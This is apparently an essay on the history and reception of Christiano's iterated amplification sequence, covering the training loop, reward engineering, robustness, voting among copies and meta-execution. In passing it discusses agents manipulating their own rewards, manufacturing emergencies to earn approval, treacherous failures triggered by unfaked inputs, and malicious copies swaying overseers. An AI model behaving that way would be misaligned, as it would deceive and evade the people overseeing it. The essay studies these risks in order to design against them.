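By late November 2018 readers had met an overseer who consults assistants and an assistant that accepts correction, but they had not seen a procedure for training one. Part three begins with that procedure. Cotra's summary reduces it to a few lines of pseudocode, which amount to four steps:

1. Start with a human, H, and an untrained model, A₀.
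2. Amplify: give H many copies of the current model, Aₙ, along with aids such as an external memory. The result is a slow team, Amplify(H, Aₙ).
3. Distil: train one fast model, Aₙ₊₁, on the team's answers or judgements.
4. Return to step 2 with Aₙ₊₁ in place of Aₙ.

In symbols, Aₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Aₙ)). H directs the team in every round, even after the assistants have overtaken H at most tasks.

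### Why each successor should be aligned

In the preface, Christiano bases the scheme on three hopes. The first is that an overseer's judgement is a safe training goal as long as the overseer is smarter than the system being trained. The second is that a system can learn from very sparse feedback, so it doesn't matter if the overseer is slow and expensive. The third is that a team of aligned agents can be smarter than any of its members and still be aligned.

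If all this is true, it follows by induction that each trained model is aligned. The starting case is H, whom Christiano assumes to be aligned. (The untrained A₀ isn't aligned with anybody, but H can ignore it.) If Aₙ is aligned, then a team of H and many copies of Aₙ is aligned too, and is smarter than a single copy. The team can therefore safely train a slightly smarter model, Aₙ₊₁, which is also aligned and can join the next team.

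Unlike a mathematical induction, this one may lose reliability at each step. Suppose each copy of the model fails once in a million decisions, the team consults 100 copies for every answer, and a single failure spoils the answer. The team then fails about once in 10,000 answers. If the next model inherits that rate, the next team fails about once in 100, and the one after that fails 63 per cent of the time. Christiano admits in "Benign model-free RL" that failure probabilities may grow exponentially in this way, and that the amplification step may have to be strong enough to offset the increase. No one had formalised the argument, and he wasn't sure it could be done.

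The hope about teams also needs evidence. In a later experiment, researchers gave 12 business tasks, ten in consultancy and two in software, to single AI agents and to organisations of agents, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The organisations did better than the single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. The organisations didn't follow Christiano's scheme, so the result doesn't refute him, but it does mean we shouldn't assume a group will behave as well as its members.

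Christiano liked the structure because it divides the problem of training an aligned AI into two problems that each look easier, though he expected at least one of them to contain almost all the difficulty.

### Five descriptions of the loop

Of the five posts, Cotra's best explains why anyone would want such a loop. Developers could reward a personal assistant for how satisfied its user eventually is. The assistant might then discover methods that no person knows, but it would be pursuing a substitute for what the user cares about. Training the assistant to copy a human expert instead is safer, but limits it to roughly what the expert can do. Cotra asks how anyone could build an AI much more capable than the best humans if we can only align systems that narrowly copy humans. The proposed answer is to use only narrow methods within each round and get the extra ability from teamwork.

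Chi Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) calls Cotra's post easy to understand but limited in scope. That seems fair, since Cotra presents the scheme as a template and says the methods needed to fill it in rely on abilities nobody has yet.

In the comments, one reader thought the loop was safe if each model imitates the team before it, but unsafe if the team instead hands out rewards that the next model tries to maximise. With imitation, if A₀ is as useless as a rock and each team consists of one human and two copies of the model, then Aₙ imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 humans, which is 1,023 people after ten rounds. The reader asked for separate names for the two designs.

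Another reader worried that an assistant rewarded for reasonable-looking actions might create emergencies in order to respond to them well. Another commenter suggested rewarding each step by how much it improves the situation, V(s₁) − V(s₀), where V is a person's intuitive rating of a situation. The objector answered that the intermediate ratings cancel, so the rewards add up to the final rating minus the initial one, and the assistant would again be maximising long-run results. The other commenter replied that this is harmless over short periods. That may be right, but it makes safety depend on how far ahead the assistant looks, which Cotra's post doesn't discuss.

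"Benign model-free RL" is the most complete outline. Model-free reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that earn reward, without first learning to predict the world and planning with those predictions. Christiano claims that every agent in the loop is benign, by the induction above, and that the last agent is as capable as anything the same learning algorithms could produce without the safety measures.

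His argument for the second claim is roughly as follows. Suppose the agents keep improving but never pass some level below what the learning algorithms can reach. If amplification can cross every such level, then enough copies of an agent close enough to this one will, given enough time, form a team above it. Distillation keeps whichever of the team's abilities the algorithms can learn, so the next agent also passes the level, which contradicts the supposition. The argument treats capability as something that can be ordered, which Christiano calls a leaky abstraction. It also assumes that amplification can cross every level, which is most of what a sceptic would dispute.

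He estimates the price as well. The extra cost of training is

*slowdown from safer training* + (*calls to the overseer per call to the agent* × *cost of the overseer relative to the agent*).

Christiano would be happy with an overhead of 10% + 0.01% × 1,000 = 20%, where the overseer costs 1,000 times as much to run as the agent but developers consult it in only one of every 10,000 trials. Training a series of agents adds to the cost. If each takes a fifth as long to train as its successor, the earlier ones together add 25% to the cost of the last. Developers could save more by training one agent that continuously helps to judge itself, but it might learn to manipulate its own rewards, which would encourage more manipulation.

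"Factored Cognition", a talk by Stuhlmüller of Ought, is about dividing up a hard problem, which neither Cotra nor Christiano shows anyone doing. A person works in a text workspace, taking small actions that need little thought, such as editing a line or handing a sub-question to someone else. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah compares this to a programming language whose basic instructions are things a human can do. Ought planned to test the arrangement on maths and programming puzzles, textbook problems and fact-checking, with people doing all the work and probably no machine learning.

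Shah also drew a distinction, implicit in the other posts, between supervising what a system does and supervising how it reasons. Developers normally score a system's results. Recorded steps in a workspace would let them supervise its reasoning, which determines whether it is aligned. The idea isn't essential to iterated amplification, which can also work with scores for results. Shah liked it partly because programs that learn from worked solutions sometimes generalise perfectly, whereas programs that see only inputs and outputs often fail on longer problems. However, people don't naturally think in explicit steps. An expert Go player relies heavily on intuition, and Shah thought that well-honed intuition beats a short stretch of explicit reasoning almost every time. Shah was still optimistic because the loop can imitate an exponentially large tree of such steps without anyone carrying out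 the whole tree.

In the toy experiments of the October 2018 paper, the researchers trained one network to imitate the hand-written program that stood in for the human. They trained a second network to predict the answers that the imitator produced when working with copies of the second network. According to OpenAI, the second network never saw a correct answer, yet it performed about as well as one trained on correct answers. The researchers were trying only to match ordinary training while using less information.

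In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano uses a working system to show that the loop can produce great skill. Like AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero improves through a cycle of slow search and fast imitation, using 1,600 steps of search for each move. The cycle needs only a way to improve on the system's first guess, not a hand-written reward for good moves. Christiano wanted an improvement step that also preserves alignment. Searching for the best way to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not preserve it, but letting a well-meaning system think for longer might.

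One reader noticed a gap in the analogy with AlphaGo Zero. Every game of Go has a winner, even when both players move at random, so the search always ends in a result that doesn't depend on the network's judgment, whereas a team that answers its own sub-questions has no such external result. The reply was that AlphaGo Zero is indeed better grounded and more likely to be stable, and that this concern had partly motivated the October experiments.

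### One template, several proposals

The five posts agree on the loop, but they differ on what passes from the team to the next model:

| Post | What the next model learns from | What the post leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated Distillation and Amplification | The team's answers, by imitation or another narrow method | How to carry out either step |
| Benign model-free RL | Rewards from the team | How to build the components, and what to do about systems that plan |
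| Factored Cognition | Small, explicit steps of human reasoning | Whether people can divide hard problems this way |
| Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts | The team's answers to toy problems | Whether it works with real people, and whether the trained model is safe |
| AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification | The team's final decisions | How to improve judgement where no rules decide who won |

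Christiano suggests on the series page, *Iterated amplification*, that readers concentrate on the clearest description. That description therefore helps with learning the loop but is a poor guide to its safety. Someone who stops after Cotra's post may conclude that the plan is to imitate people and that imitation makes it safe. But Christiano mostly had reinforcement learning in mind, because he doubted that imitation could compete with it.

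He later described iterated amplification as a general framework for any algorithm that combines an amplification step with a distillation step. He didn't consider the human essential, and thought developers might start from a simple "core" of corrigible reasoning instead. When someone asked what would fall outside the framework, he said it wasn't obvious to him. He excluded debate, though he and Geoffrey Irving, who worked on it, expected debate and amplification to either both succeed or both fail. Such a broad framework is useful for organising research, but it makes the proposal hard to criticise, since an objection to one version may not apply to another.

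### The three open components

In "Benign model-free RL", Christiano assumes working solutions to three problems. *Reward learning* has to turn the overseer's judgement into a reward that a weaker agent can learn from. *Robustness* has to keep that agent benign, though possibly incompetent, in situations unlike its training. These two together make up distillation. *Amplification* has to produce a stronger overseer without giving it new aims.

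Parts four and five take up all three. After an overview, "Directions and desiderata for AI alignment", part four states each problem in a post of its own, and part five offers possible approaches:

| Component | Problem, in part four | Approaches, in part five |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learning | The reward engineering problem | Thoughts on reward engineering |
| Robustness | Learning with catastrophes | Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance |
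| Amplification | Capability amplification | Reliability amplification; Security amplification; Meta-execution |

The curation helped most with these later posts. A blog reader would have had trouble seeing how an essay on voting among copies of an AI related to one on catastrophes. The series places both in a list of things the training loop needs.

### Rewards from a smarter overseer

Reward engineering is the problem of designing feedback so that an agent that earns high rewards also behaves as we want. Christiano assumes that the overseer is smarter than the agent. This would be an odd assumption about advanced AI in general, but amplification is supposed to make it true in every round.

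The overseer could score the agent's actions directly, have the agent imitate the overseer, or let the agent infer a reward from the overseer's behaviour. Imitation and inference both work poorly when the agent cannot do what the overseer does, because a failed copy of a clever plan may be worse than a simple plan carried out well. Direct scoring avoids this problem but takes a great deal of the overseer's time. In his summary of the essay for the Alignment Newsletter, Shah thought direct scoring was the most promising of the three if the agent could learn from only occasional scores.

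A smarter overseer can still be fooled, because the agent knows how it reached its answer and the overseer doesn't. If the task is to draw an original picture, the agent can copy an existing one with small changes, and an overseer who sees only the finished picture may reward the agent for originality. Shah considered this the strongest argument that any solution to alignment has to include transparency, a way to see how a system arrives at its output.

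In "Thoughts on reward engineering", Christiano considers what happens when the overseer's scores are inconsistent. An overseer deciding whether Alice should have a cup of coffee might estimate her happiness a year later with and without it. If each estimate could easily be off by ten points on a scale of 100, and the coffee makes a difference of a hundredth of a point, the overseer learns almost nothing by comparing them. Considering both actions together and judging which is preferable works better, because whatever they have in common cancels out. Even so, Christiano didn't expect a human judge's preferences to be consistent across all possible outcomes. He hoped they would be right in sufficiently obvious cases and a noisy guide in complicated ones.

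Readers had trouble reconciling these essays with the simple picture of distillation. In Cotra's account, a fast model learns to do what a smarter team already does. But in discussions of how an overseer can know enough to judge an agent, the agent seemed more capable than its overseer in some respects, and one reader asked why this had changed. The reply was that reinforcement learning can discover things the overseer didn't know, and that a scheme without reinforcement learning couldn't compete. Ensuring that the overseer also learns whatever the agent has discovered is therefore a separate task, which the "Distill" step in the pseudocode includes but doesn't spell out.

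### Preparing for the worst case

"Learning with catastrophes" concerns mistakes so bad that they must not happen even once. Ordinary training improves average performance, which is enough for a spelling checker because an occasional mistake does little harm. But an agent that causes a disaster in one case out of a million can have an excellent average score, and the developers may never see the disaster in testing.

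"Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance" covers three ways to look for such failures. The first is adversarial training, the remedy Christiano had favoured in "Corrigibility", but an adversarial search can miss inputs or be unable to fake the event that would trigger a treacherous system's failure. The second is verification, which tries to prove that a system satisfies some condition on every input in a large class, though the proof covers only the condition that somebody managed to write down. The third is transparency, which would let people inspect a system's reasoning and notice a dangerous tendency before it leads to action, but they would have to understand what the network is doing.

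In "Benign model-free RL", Christiano names robustness as the largest technical uncertainty, although he gives the basic strategy "a very good chance, perhaps as high as 50%" of eventually working. Yudkowsky had already objected that Christiano tended to reason as if training for some behaviour produced exactly that behaviour. Yudkowsky expected training to produce something that mostly conforms to the intended behaviour but departs from it in many strange ways, and he doubted that anyone could build a large, dependable system out of such parts.

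Under the AlphaGo Zero post, another reader doubted that a safe version could keep up with its rivals. The reader imagined OpenAI building a general AI as fast as it could on ten million dollars a year, and asked how much longer an aligned one would take if distillation used only safe supervised learning. The reader gave a 3 per cent chance that it would take at most 1.2 times as long, 10 per cent for at most five times and 60 per cent for at most a hundred times, which leaves a 40 per cent chance that it would take longer still. The reader argued that an unrestricted search over possible networks will usually find something stronger than a search confined to networks that people can trust. These figures and Christiano's 50 per cent are all guesses, and they concern different versions of the scheme, since Christiano's is for one that uses reinforcement learning.

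### What a team can reach

"Capability amplification" describes the problem of turning a weak *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, into a better one by spending more time and computing power. Policy B is *reachable* from policy A if a chain of amplification steps starting from A leads to a policy at least as good as B. Ideally, every policy would be reachable from some very simple one.

An *obstruction* is a barrier that no amount of amplification can cross. More exactly, it divides all policies into a lower and an upper set, where amplifying a policy in the lower set never produces one as good as any in the upper set. People who can only add face no obstruction to multiplying, because they can add repeatedly. The readers who doubted that a billion people with a day each could master calculus were in effect claiming that an obstruction exists. The definition doesn't settle who is right,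 but it makes the disagreement specific enough to investigate. Theorists can look for tasks that seem out of reach, and experimenters such as Ought can test whether people manage them.

Shah thought the essay might also help researchers find the hard part of alignment. Having plenty of time and computing power might make the problem easier, because a person who could think for very long would probably surpass today's human performance, though it remains uncertain whether a structured team can do the same. Starting from a weak policy doesn't make the problem easier, since anyone can start from a network with random settings.

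### Voting among copies

Splitting work among many copies gives errors many chances to enter. "Reliability amplification", an essay from October 2016, borrows a remedy from computing, which is to do the same job several times and take a vote. Evans and Schulman (2003), writing about circuits with faulty parts, give the formula for a vote among three. If each answer is wrong independently with probability *a*, the majority is wrong with probability

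*a*³ + 3*a*²(1 − *a*).

The first term is the chance that all three are wrong, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. For *a* = 0.1 this gives 0.001 + 0.027 = 0.028, so the vote removes 72 per cent of the errors.

The result depends on the errors being independent. Suppose half of each copy's errors have a cause shared by all three, such as a misleading sentence in the question. Each copy is still wrong with probability 0.1, but the majority is now wrong with probability 0.058, and adding voters cannot bring that below 0.05. If the copies always fail together, voting does not reduce the error rate at all. And on a question that each copy gets wrong nine times in ten, even independent voting raises the chance of a wrong answer from 0.9 to 0.972. A reader raised this last problem in a comment on the essay. In iterated amplification the voters are copies of the same trained model,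 so one should expect shared errors.

Evans and Schulman recall John von Neumann's observation that voting can't make a computation reliable if the component that takes the majority fails with probability one-sixth or more. Christiano's scheme has no separate component to count votes, because the agents judge the proposals themselves. Three agents discuss the problem, and each proposes an action. They then vote for the proposals they approve of, and the system picks at random among the most popular. If one agent is malicious, the outcome depends on whether the other two can recognise a good proposal or recognise each other.

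Christiano lists several reasons why this is harder than checking arithmetic. A sum has one right answer, but a practical question may have 99 good answers and a single bad one. If the agents choose at random and can't agree on which answers are good, no vote will reduce the chance of a bad answer below 1 per cent. In a task with many steps, each agent may have its own plan, so if the group takes one agent's first step and that agent then fails, the others can't carry on. A malicious agent that is much smarter than the rest can sway the discussion, and arguing takes time that the agents could spend on the problem.

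Voting therefore reduces capability somewhat, while capability amplification makes the agents somewhat less reliable. Alternating the two has to produce a net gain. Suppose that a round of capability amplification adds three units of ability and makes failure ten times as likely. If a round of voting removes one unit and makes failure ten times less likely, one round of each adds two units and leaves reliability unchanged. But if voting only halves the failure rate, offsetting the tenfold increase takes about 3.3 rounds, and the agents end up less capable than they started. Christiano thought a net gain "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing", and warned that cascading failures could otherwise be fatal to any attempt to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

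He also notes that the problem is milder under reinforcement learning. If the overseer scores actions from 0 to 1 and gives a wrong score 1 per cent of the time, an action's average score changes by at most 0.01, so an agent that maximises its average score will still avoid terrible actions. How much reliability amplification matters therefore depends on which of the versions in part three a developer has in mind.

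### Inputs chosen to do harm

Some failures are systematic. A particular argument or image might mislead every copy of an overseer whenever it appears. "Security amplification" is about making such inputs harder to find. Christiano prefers to measure how hard it is to find a bad input rather than what proportion of inputs are bad, since an opponent will search for the rare ones. If every round multiplied the difficulty, finding one would eventually become impractical.

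His candidate method is "Meta-execution", described in the last post in the series. Suppose the team has to decide whether an email is a fraud. One copy of H receives the question with a pointer, in effect a label that stands for the email, and asks other copies smaller questions about it, such as whether its first sentence makes a request. Those copies may pass on still smaller questions, until a copy looks at only a word or two. No copy therefore reads a manipulative paragraph in full. Saunders had pieced together this restricted overseer from the blog and compared its inputs to two-word phrases.

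The copies together still have to understand the email. They may be unable to do the work without reconstructing its argument well enough to judge it, but in doing so they may also reconstruct what made it persuasive. Restricting what each person sees could also create the kind of obstruction that capability amplification has to avoid. Christiano needed a level of restriction that was safe and still allowed the team to do everything. The series gives reasons to look for one but no proof that it exists.

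A reader on LessWrong pointed out another problem with the design. Meta-execution uses the stronger form of HCH, in which a person can return to the same helper and continue the conversation. Once a helper is more capable than H, the easiest way to solve a problem may be to keep asking that helper instead of dividing the work. The result would be one powerful agent thinking for a long time, with H as a bystander. H could follow an instruction not to do this, but the reader thought that would make the scheme more secure at the expense of capability.

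### How well the order holds the pieces together

The order Christiano gave the four posts on amplification shows why each was necessary. A team gains ability but also has more random failures. Voting deals with some of these failures but not with inputs that fool every voter, and meta-execution is a response to such inputs. Christiano hadn't written the posts as chapters, and "Reliability amplification" still reports that the voting scheme had moved an item in his code from "FIXME: will fail" to "TODO: needs improvement".

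Elsewhere, the order of the posts only places unsolved problems next to each other. One reader asked whether techniques for worst-case performance, if they worked perfectly, would make reliability amplification unnecessary. The question is natural because both are supposed to prevent rare disasters and appear consecutively in part five. A new page comparing them might have answered the question, but Christiano added only the short introductions to each part.

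The delays made some connections harder to see. In "Benign model-free RL", posted on 2 December, Christiano calls meta-execution his preferred approach to capability amplification, but the explanation of meta-execution came 68 days later.

No post adds up the overhead of using all the methods at once, either. Christiano's acceptable overhead of 20 per cent assumes an overseer a thousand times as expensive as the agent. If the team takes a vote among three copies wherever it used to consult one, the overseer becomes three times as expensive and the overhead rises to 40 per cent. Dividing an email into two-word pieces would presumably raise the overhead much more.

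The largest gap is between part one and part three. "An unaligned benchmark" describes an unsafe system that a safe AI is supposed to match. That system learns to predict the world and searches for plans that lead to high scores. "Benign model-free RL" covers only the parts of a system that work without such planning. Christiano says in that post that planning systems are a likely sticking point and need further research, but none of the later posts is devoted to them.

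## The first readers, 2018 to 2020

Shah's newsletter, sent by email and also available on LessWrong, covered the series as it came out. The issue of 5 November 2018, five days before Christiano's preface appeared, led with the opening of the Forum. The three opening series were meant to teach the field's key ideas, so Shah expected to highlight every post in them. Shah instead gave each series its own heading and told subscribers to treat the posts under it "as if I had highlighted them".

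An Alignment Newsletter from about the first week of December repeats the instruction as its only highlight. It begins with summaries of "Corrigibility", Cotra's post and "Benign model-free RL" from the amplification series. Shah called Cotra's post a great simple explanation but had little to add because he had "talked about iterated amplification so much in this newsletter already". Regular subscribers had therefore met the idea before the Forum opened, and the series let them read the essays behind the summaries.

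Some of the newsletter's readers probably read only the summaries. In the November issue, Shah advised people to skip the preface to the value-learning series if they were only going to read the summaries, so Shah evidently expected some to do that. Such readers could learn what Christiano thought about corrigibility without leaving a vote or a comment on the essay. Their number can't be estimated from the newsletter's scores on LessWrong, because people who read an issue by email had no reason to vote on the copy there. Seven issues from between November 2018 and February 2019 have 17 to 24 points each, and five of them have no comments.

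Shah was also compiling one of the three series, so he was not an independent observer of the launch. His newsletter shows that the amplification essays reached an audience interested in alignment research, but not that anyone outside the Forum's circle had singled them out.

### Votes and comments

The table gives LessWrong scores and comment totals for the preface and 14 of the posts. The counts come from GreaterWrong's listings of LessWrong posts, including those for late November 2018 and January 2019. They date from between December 2024 and September 2025, so they include votes and comments from six years of later readers. By then the totals had almost stopped changing. For example, "Directions and desiderata for AI alignment" had 48 points and one comment in both December 2024 and June 2025.

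| Post | Points | Comments | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preface | 44 | 8 | 28 May 2025 |
| The Steering Problem | 44 | 12 | 28 May 2025 |
| Clarifying "AI Alignment" | 67 | 84 | 28 May 2025 |
| Prosaic AI alignment | 48 | 10 | 23 May 2025 |
| Approval-directed agents | 31 | 10 | 23 May 2025 |
| Approval-directed bootstrapping | 24 | 0 | 23 May 2025 |
| Humans Consulting HCH | 39 | 9 | 23 May 2025 |
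| Corrigibility | 57 | 8 | 23 May 2025 |
| AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification | 33 | 23 | 3 June 2025 |
| Directions and desiderata for AI alignment | 48 | 1 | 3 June 2025 |
| The reward engineering problem | 26 | 3 | 21 Dec 2024 |
| Capability amplification | 24 | 8 | 21 Dec 2024 |
| Learning with catastrophes | 27 | 9 | 17 Sept 2025 |
| Reliability amplification | 24 | 3 | 7 June 2025 |
| Security amplification | 21 | 2 | 7 June 2025 |

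These 15 posts have 190 comments in total, 84 of them on "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'". The short essay on AlphaGo Zero has 23. Half of the posts have eight comments or fewer. The two on making a team of agents reliable and secure have five between them, although they describe some of the least finished parts of the scheme.

The definition was popular because anyone who used the word "alignment" had a stake in what it meant and could join the argument without knowing how distillation works. Much of its 84-comment thread is a long exchange among a few people, chiefly Shah, Dai and Christiano, whereas the eight comments under *Capability amplification* come from seven people. One of them, Liam Donovan, had read as far as the conclusion and was very surprised to find Christiano calling the problem "less tractable than the other research problems I've outlined". A comment total therefore reflects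 how long people argued and is a poor measure of how many read the post.

The votes are more even. The preface and the posts from the first two parts average 44 points, and the later ones in the table average 29. Shah's value-learning series alternated with Christiano's in January, and readers treated the two about equally. Five of Shah's series' posts from that month, one of them by Christiano, average 29 points and 8.4 comments, and the five amplification posts in the table from the same weeks average 32 points and 8.8 comments. The drop therefore probably wasn't caused by something specific to amplification, such as the essays becoming more technical or the 32-day break in part three.

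LessWrong's readers were still interested in alignment. Shah's post about *Reframing Superintelligence*, a new report by Eric Drexler of the Future of Humanity Institute, appeared on 8 January, the day before the AlphaGo Zero essay, and has 122 points and 77 comments. On 13 January, Christiano posted the reprinted overview "Directions and desiderata for AI alignment" and "Towards formalizing universality", a long, highly technical new essay that was not in the series. According to GreaterWrong, the reprint has 48 points and one comment, and the new essay has 27 points and 19 comments. One pair of posts can't prove much, but it makes sense that readers would upvote a good introduction to old ideas and comment more on an unfinished new argument that they could help correct. Researchers who had questions about the older essays had also had years to ask them on the blog.

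On 15 November 2018 the Forum published Christiano's "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'" and, about five hours later, the full text of *Embedded Agency* in a single post. *Embedded Agency* has 209 points, three times as many as Christiano's essay, but 17 comments, a fifth as many. Compared with *Embedded Agency*, amplification therefore did better that day by comments than by votes.

In September 2025, "Capability amplification" had 24 points on LessWrong but only eight on the Forum. The Forum's separate score should in principle be a better guide to what researchers thought, but eight points could come from just a few members with high karma, so a score that small is too sensitive to individual votes to rank one technical post against another.

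Some of the discussion also appeared only on LessWrong. Seven of the eight posts in the first two parts have 133 comments there in total, while the Forum's page for the series shows 86 for all eight. Even allowing for different counting dates, roughly a third of the comments seem to be missing from the Forum, including all nine under the essay on HCH.

Other discussion was private. On 12 January 2019, Dai posted a question titled "Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs?" It has 101 points, more than any amplification post in the table, so the complaint evidently mattered to readers. If researchers were commenting on one another's drafts in private, a short comment thread under a technical essay could mean either that nobody was interested or that interested readers were discussing it elsewhere.

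### The 2018 Review

In its first annual Review, LessWrong asked users to nominate, review and vote on the posts of 2018 after at least a year had passed, to counter the habit of rewarding whatever is popular that week. According to the *2018 Review* results, which the team announced in early 2020, 59 of the 430 eligible users voted on 75 posts, 20 of them about AI. Each voter had 500 points, and stronger votes used disproportionately more of them. For example, one person used 465 points to give a single post a score of −30.

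"Embedded Agents", the opening post of *Embedded Agency*, ranked first. No amplification post is in the overall top 15 or among the nine leading AI posts named in the announcement. Only the amplification sequence's preface and first 11 posts were eligible, because the rest came out in 2019.

But voters ranked Christiano's "Arguments about fast takeoff", on how suddenly AI might transform the economy, fourth overall. Zhu's FAQ on Christiano's research, which the Forum had dropped from the planned series, came seventh among the AI posts. Larks's survey of the year's safety research, which compares each organisation's output with its budget to help donors, came ninth.

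One reader asked whether Alignment Forum users would have chosen the same AI posts, and the team published a separate count of their votes. The team singled out the rise of "Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?" into the top ten of all posts. Christiano wrote this post too, and in it he asks whether the smallest program that performs a task could still contain an unwanted optimiser with aims of its own. The question bears directly on robustness, which the series treats as one of its three missing components, but Christiano had not included the post in the series.

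"Clarifying 'AI Alignment'" did better than the other essays in the series. It has two written reviews, while the other November posts in the table have none. One begins by restating Christiano's definition. The other, by Shah, explains that the nomination was partly due to Shah's own comment under the essay, which divided the problem into motivation and competence. Shah still agreed with that comment and supported including the post. Shah had also found another argument for the narrow definition, which is that it seems to generalise *assistance games*, mathematical models in which an AI tries to serve a human whose goals it does not know at the start. Discussion on the Forum had therefore helped a reprinted essay reach the Review.

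A file in LessWrong's software, *reviewWinnerCategories.ts*, lists the winning posts from this and later Reviews. "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'" is the only post from the amplification series in its AI category. The category also includes Zhu's FAQ and Yudkowsky's "Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal", which predates the Forum. A reviewer of "Challenges" recalled it as perhaps the first real conversation about Christiano's work that they had seen between two people who disagreed deeply, and also valued Yudkowsky's later argument under the FAQ. For this reader at least, open disagreement had made the programme clearer than Christiano's essays alone.

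The rankings are rough. The median post got votes from 17 people, and the team thought two or three moderate votes could move a post by about ten places. For half of the voting period, the posts with the fewest nominations also appeared at the top of the page, where 15 to 30 per cent more people voted on them. These problems don't put first place for "Embedded Agents" in doubt, but a gap of a few places lower down doesn't mean much.

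Karma only weakly predicted how a post would do in the Review. A reader calculated that the correlation between the two was 0.355, or 0.425 without one extreme case, which means that karma accounts for only 13 to 18 per cent of the variation in Review scores. The modest karma of the amplification posts therefore did not rule out recognition. "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'" was recognised with 67 points of karma, while many posts with more karma were not.

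Both series launched with the site and received the same treatment in Shah's newsletter, but *Embedded Agency* did much better. This may be partly because Garrabrant and Demski wrote it for the launch and began with an overview that Shah found "intuitive and easy to understand". The amplification series had no new overview of its scheme, and Cotra's summary came tenth, after two weeks of essays about problems and intuitions. Most of its essays were also reprints, and people asked to name the best posts of 2018 may not have readily thought of something they had read on a blog in 2016. The one essay that did succeed was among the few that Christiano had written in 2018.

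The subject could have mattered as much as the presentation. LessWrong grew out of the writings of a co-founder of MIRI, and its voters may have liked MIRI's questions more. Slepnev reported in *Announcement*, published in January 2019, that *Embedded Agency* also won one of two first prizes of $7,500 in a round of the AI Alignment Prize. Christiano funded the prize, so it is hardly a mark against his series that it won nothing.

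### A question about DeepMind's agenda

The clearest record of how another researcher understood amplification that autumn is a conversation. On 20 November 2018, ten days after the preface, a post on LessWrong announced *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda from DeepMind. The paper begins with tasks that have no ready measure of success, such as running a business. People want a system to find brilliant solutions like AlphaGo's Move 37, which no human would have recommended and which changed the course of the game, but they don't want it to exploit a bug in its simulator. To tell such cases apart, the agent has to learn what its user intends.

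Reward modelling, the approach behind reinforcement learning from human feedback, works only if the user can judge the results. For harder tasks, the agenda proposes applying the method recursively, so that agents trained on easier tasks help the user judge the next agent. To help the user judge a novel written by an AI, for example, simpler assistants might summarise the plot, check the grammar and look for contradictions between chapters.

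DeepMind's agenda was very close to having an overseer consult assistants, as one commenter noticed. The DeepMind researchers cited iterated amplification, but an earlier post by Christiano had proposed applying reward modelling recursively as one way to carry out that scheme. The commenter wondered whether the researchers had read the post, and asked whether their agenda was a subset of Christiano's. If so, the commenter was pleased that Christiano's agenda would get more resources, but disappointed that DeepMind probably had no independent approach to offer.

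Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors, answered that he was "not entirely sure" and that other people also seemed to struggle to understand Christiano's agenda. While developing recursive reward modelling, he and his colleagues had understood amplification as something quite different, which they named "imitating expert reasoning" after consulting Christiano and Stuhlmüller. Leike found Cotra's summary and Christiano's latest paper the clearest accounts, but still couldn't say how the paper fitted into the wider agenda, and passed the question to Christiano.

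Christiano replied that recursive reward modelling fit his framework, though he understood that the DeepMind researchers had arrived at it mostly independently. He had introduced iterated amplification mainly as a tool for analysis, not to claim ideas as his own. He now thought it had been naive to expect people to distinguish the two, and hoped he had not made it much harder for others to get credit for ideas that happened to fit the framework.

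The exchange is strong evidence that the programme was hard to follow. Leike worked on the same problem at a leading company and had discussed the comparison with Christiano, yet he was still unsure what "amplification" covered. The exchange is weak evidence about the series, which had only just reached "Prosaic AI alignment" on the day of the announcement. Cotra's summary did not appear on the Forum until 30 November, and the series linked to the paper only in January. The two accounts that Leike recommended were available outside the series.

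The Forum still hosted a kind of exchange that had rarely happened on the blog. A reader asked an awkward question in public, a researcher admitted to being confused, and Christiano answered with a short statement of what he meant by the framework, all in one place where later readers could find it. Curating old essays could not have produced that answer, and Christiano never added it to the series. GreaterWrong showed 34 points and 12 comments on the announcement in May 2025, so a reader choosing posts by those numbers would have had no reason to open it.

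### Four announcements in one month

Even with better counts, it would be hard to credit the series with the attention that amplification received. On 2 October 2018, 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, released a long podcast interview in which Christiano discussed iterated amplification and prosaic AI. The technical paper followed on 19 October, and OpenAI announced it on 22 October. The Forum opened on 29 October, and the preface appeared on 10 November. Someone who took up the subject that winter might have done so because of any of these, or because a colleague mentioned one.

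Suppose that Lena hears the podcast in early October, reads OpenAI's announcement, and goes looking for more. She finds "Corrigibility" on the Forum and votes for it. Her vote adds to the total for the series, though the podcast brought her there. Tomás first hears of amplification through the Forum and reads the whole series. When he writes his own paper, he cites the October research paper because it has experiments and looks more like something one should cite. His citation adds nothing to the visible record of the series, even though the series taught him the idea. Votes can therefore overstate the series' role in introducing readers to amplification, while citations can understate it, and nobody knows how many readers of either kind there were.

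A citation is most informative when it points to the Forum's copy of an essay that was already on Christiano's blog, because it then shows which copy the author used, though not how the author first came across the essay. Similarity of ideas is even weaker evidence of influence, since a later proposal that resembles amplification may have been developed independently of both the series and the blog. Christiano told Leike that developers would quite likely arrive at training methods of this form "even if people never read anything I write". He pointed out that researchers had published AlphaGo Zero and another method that alternates search with imitation around the same time as his own work.

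Interest in the programme also clearly predates all four announcements. Zhu's FAQ, from July 2018, has more points than any amplification post in the table and more comments than all but one. Later votes may account for some of its lead, but the long argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano beneath it began before the Forum existed.

The Forum's builders could have separated some of these influences. Their server logs would show how many visitors opened the preface, how many went on to the second post, and whether they came from OpenAI's site or the newsletter. Traffic to the old blog before and after November would show whether the series found new readers or moved existing ones. The team would have needed to ask readers whether the order of the essays helped them understand the ideas. It had surveyed 34 researchers before the launch about what they wanted to read, and could have asked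 the same people a year later to explain what amplification was. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, from 2020, calls the series "quite difficult to understand", which suggests how some of them might have replied. It lists the series beside Cotra's post, Zhu's FAQ and the 80,000 Hours interview, none of which was a complete guide either.

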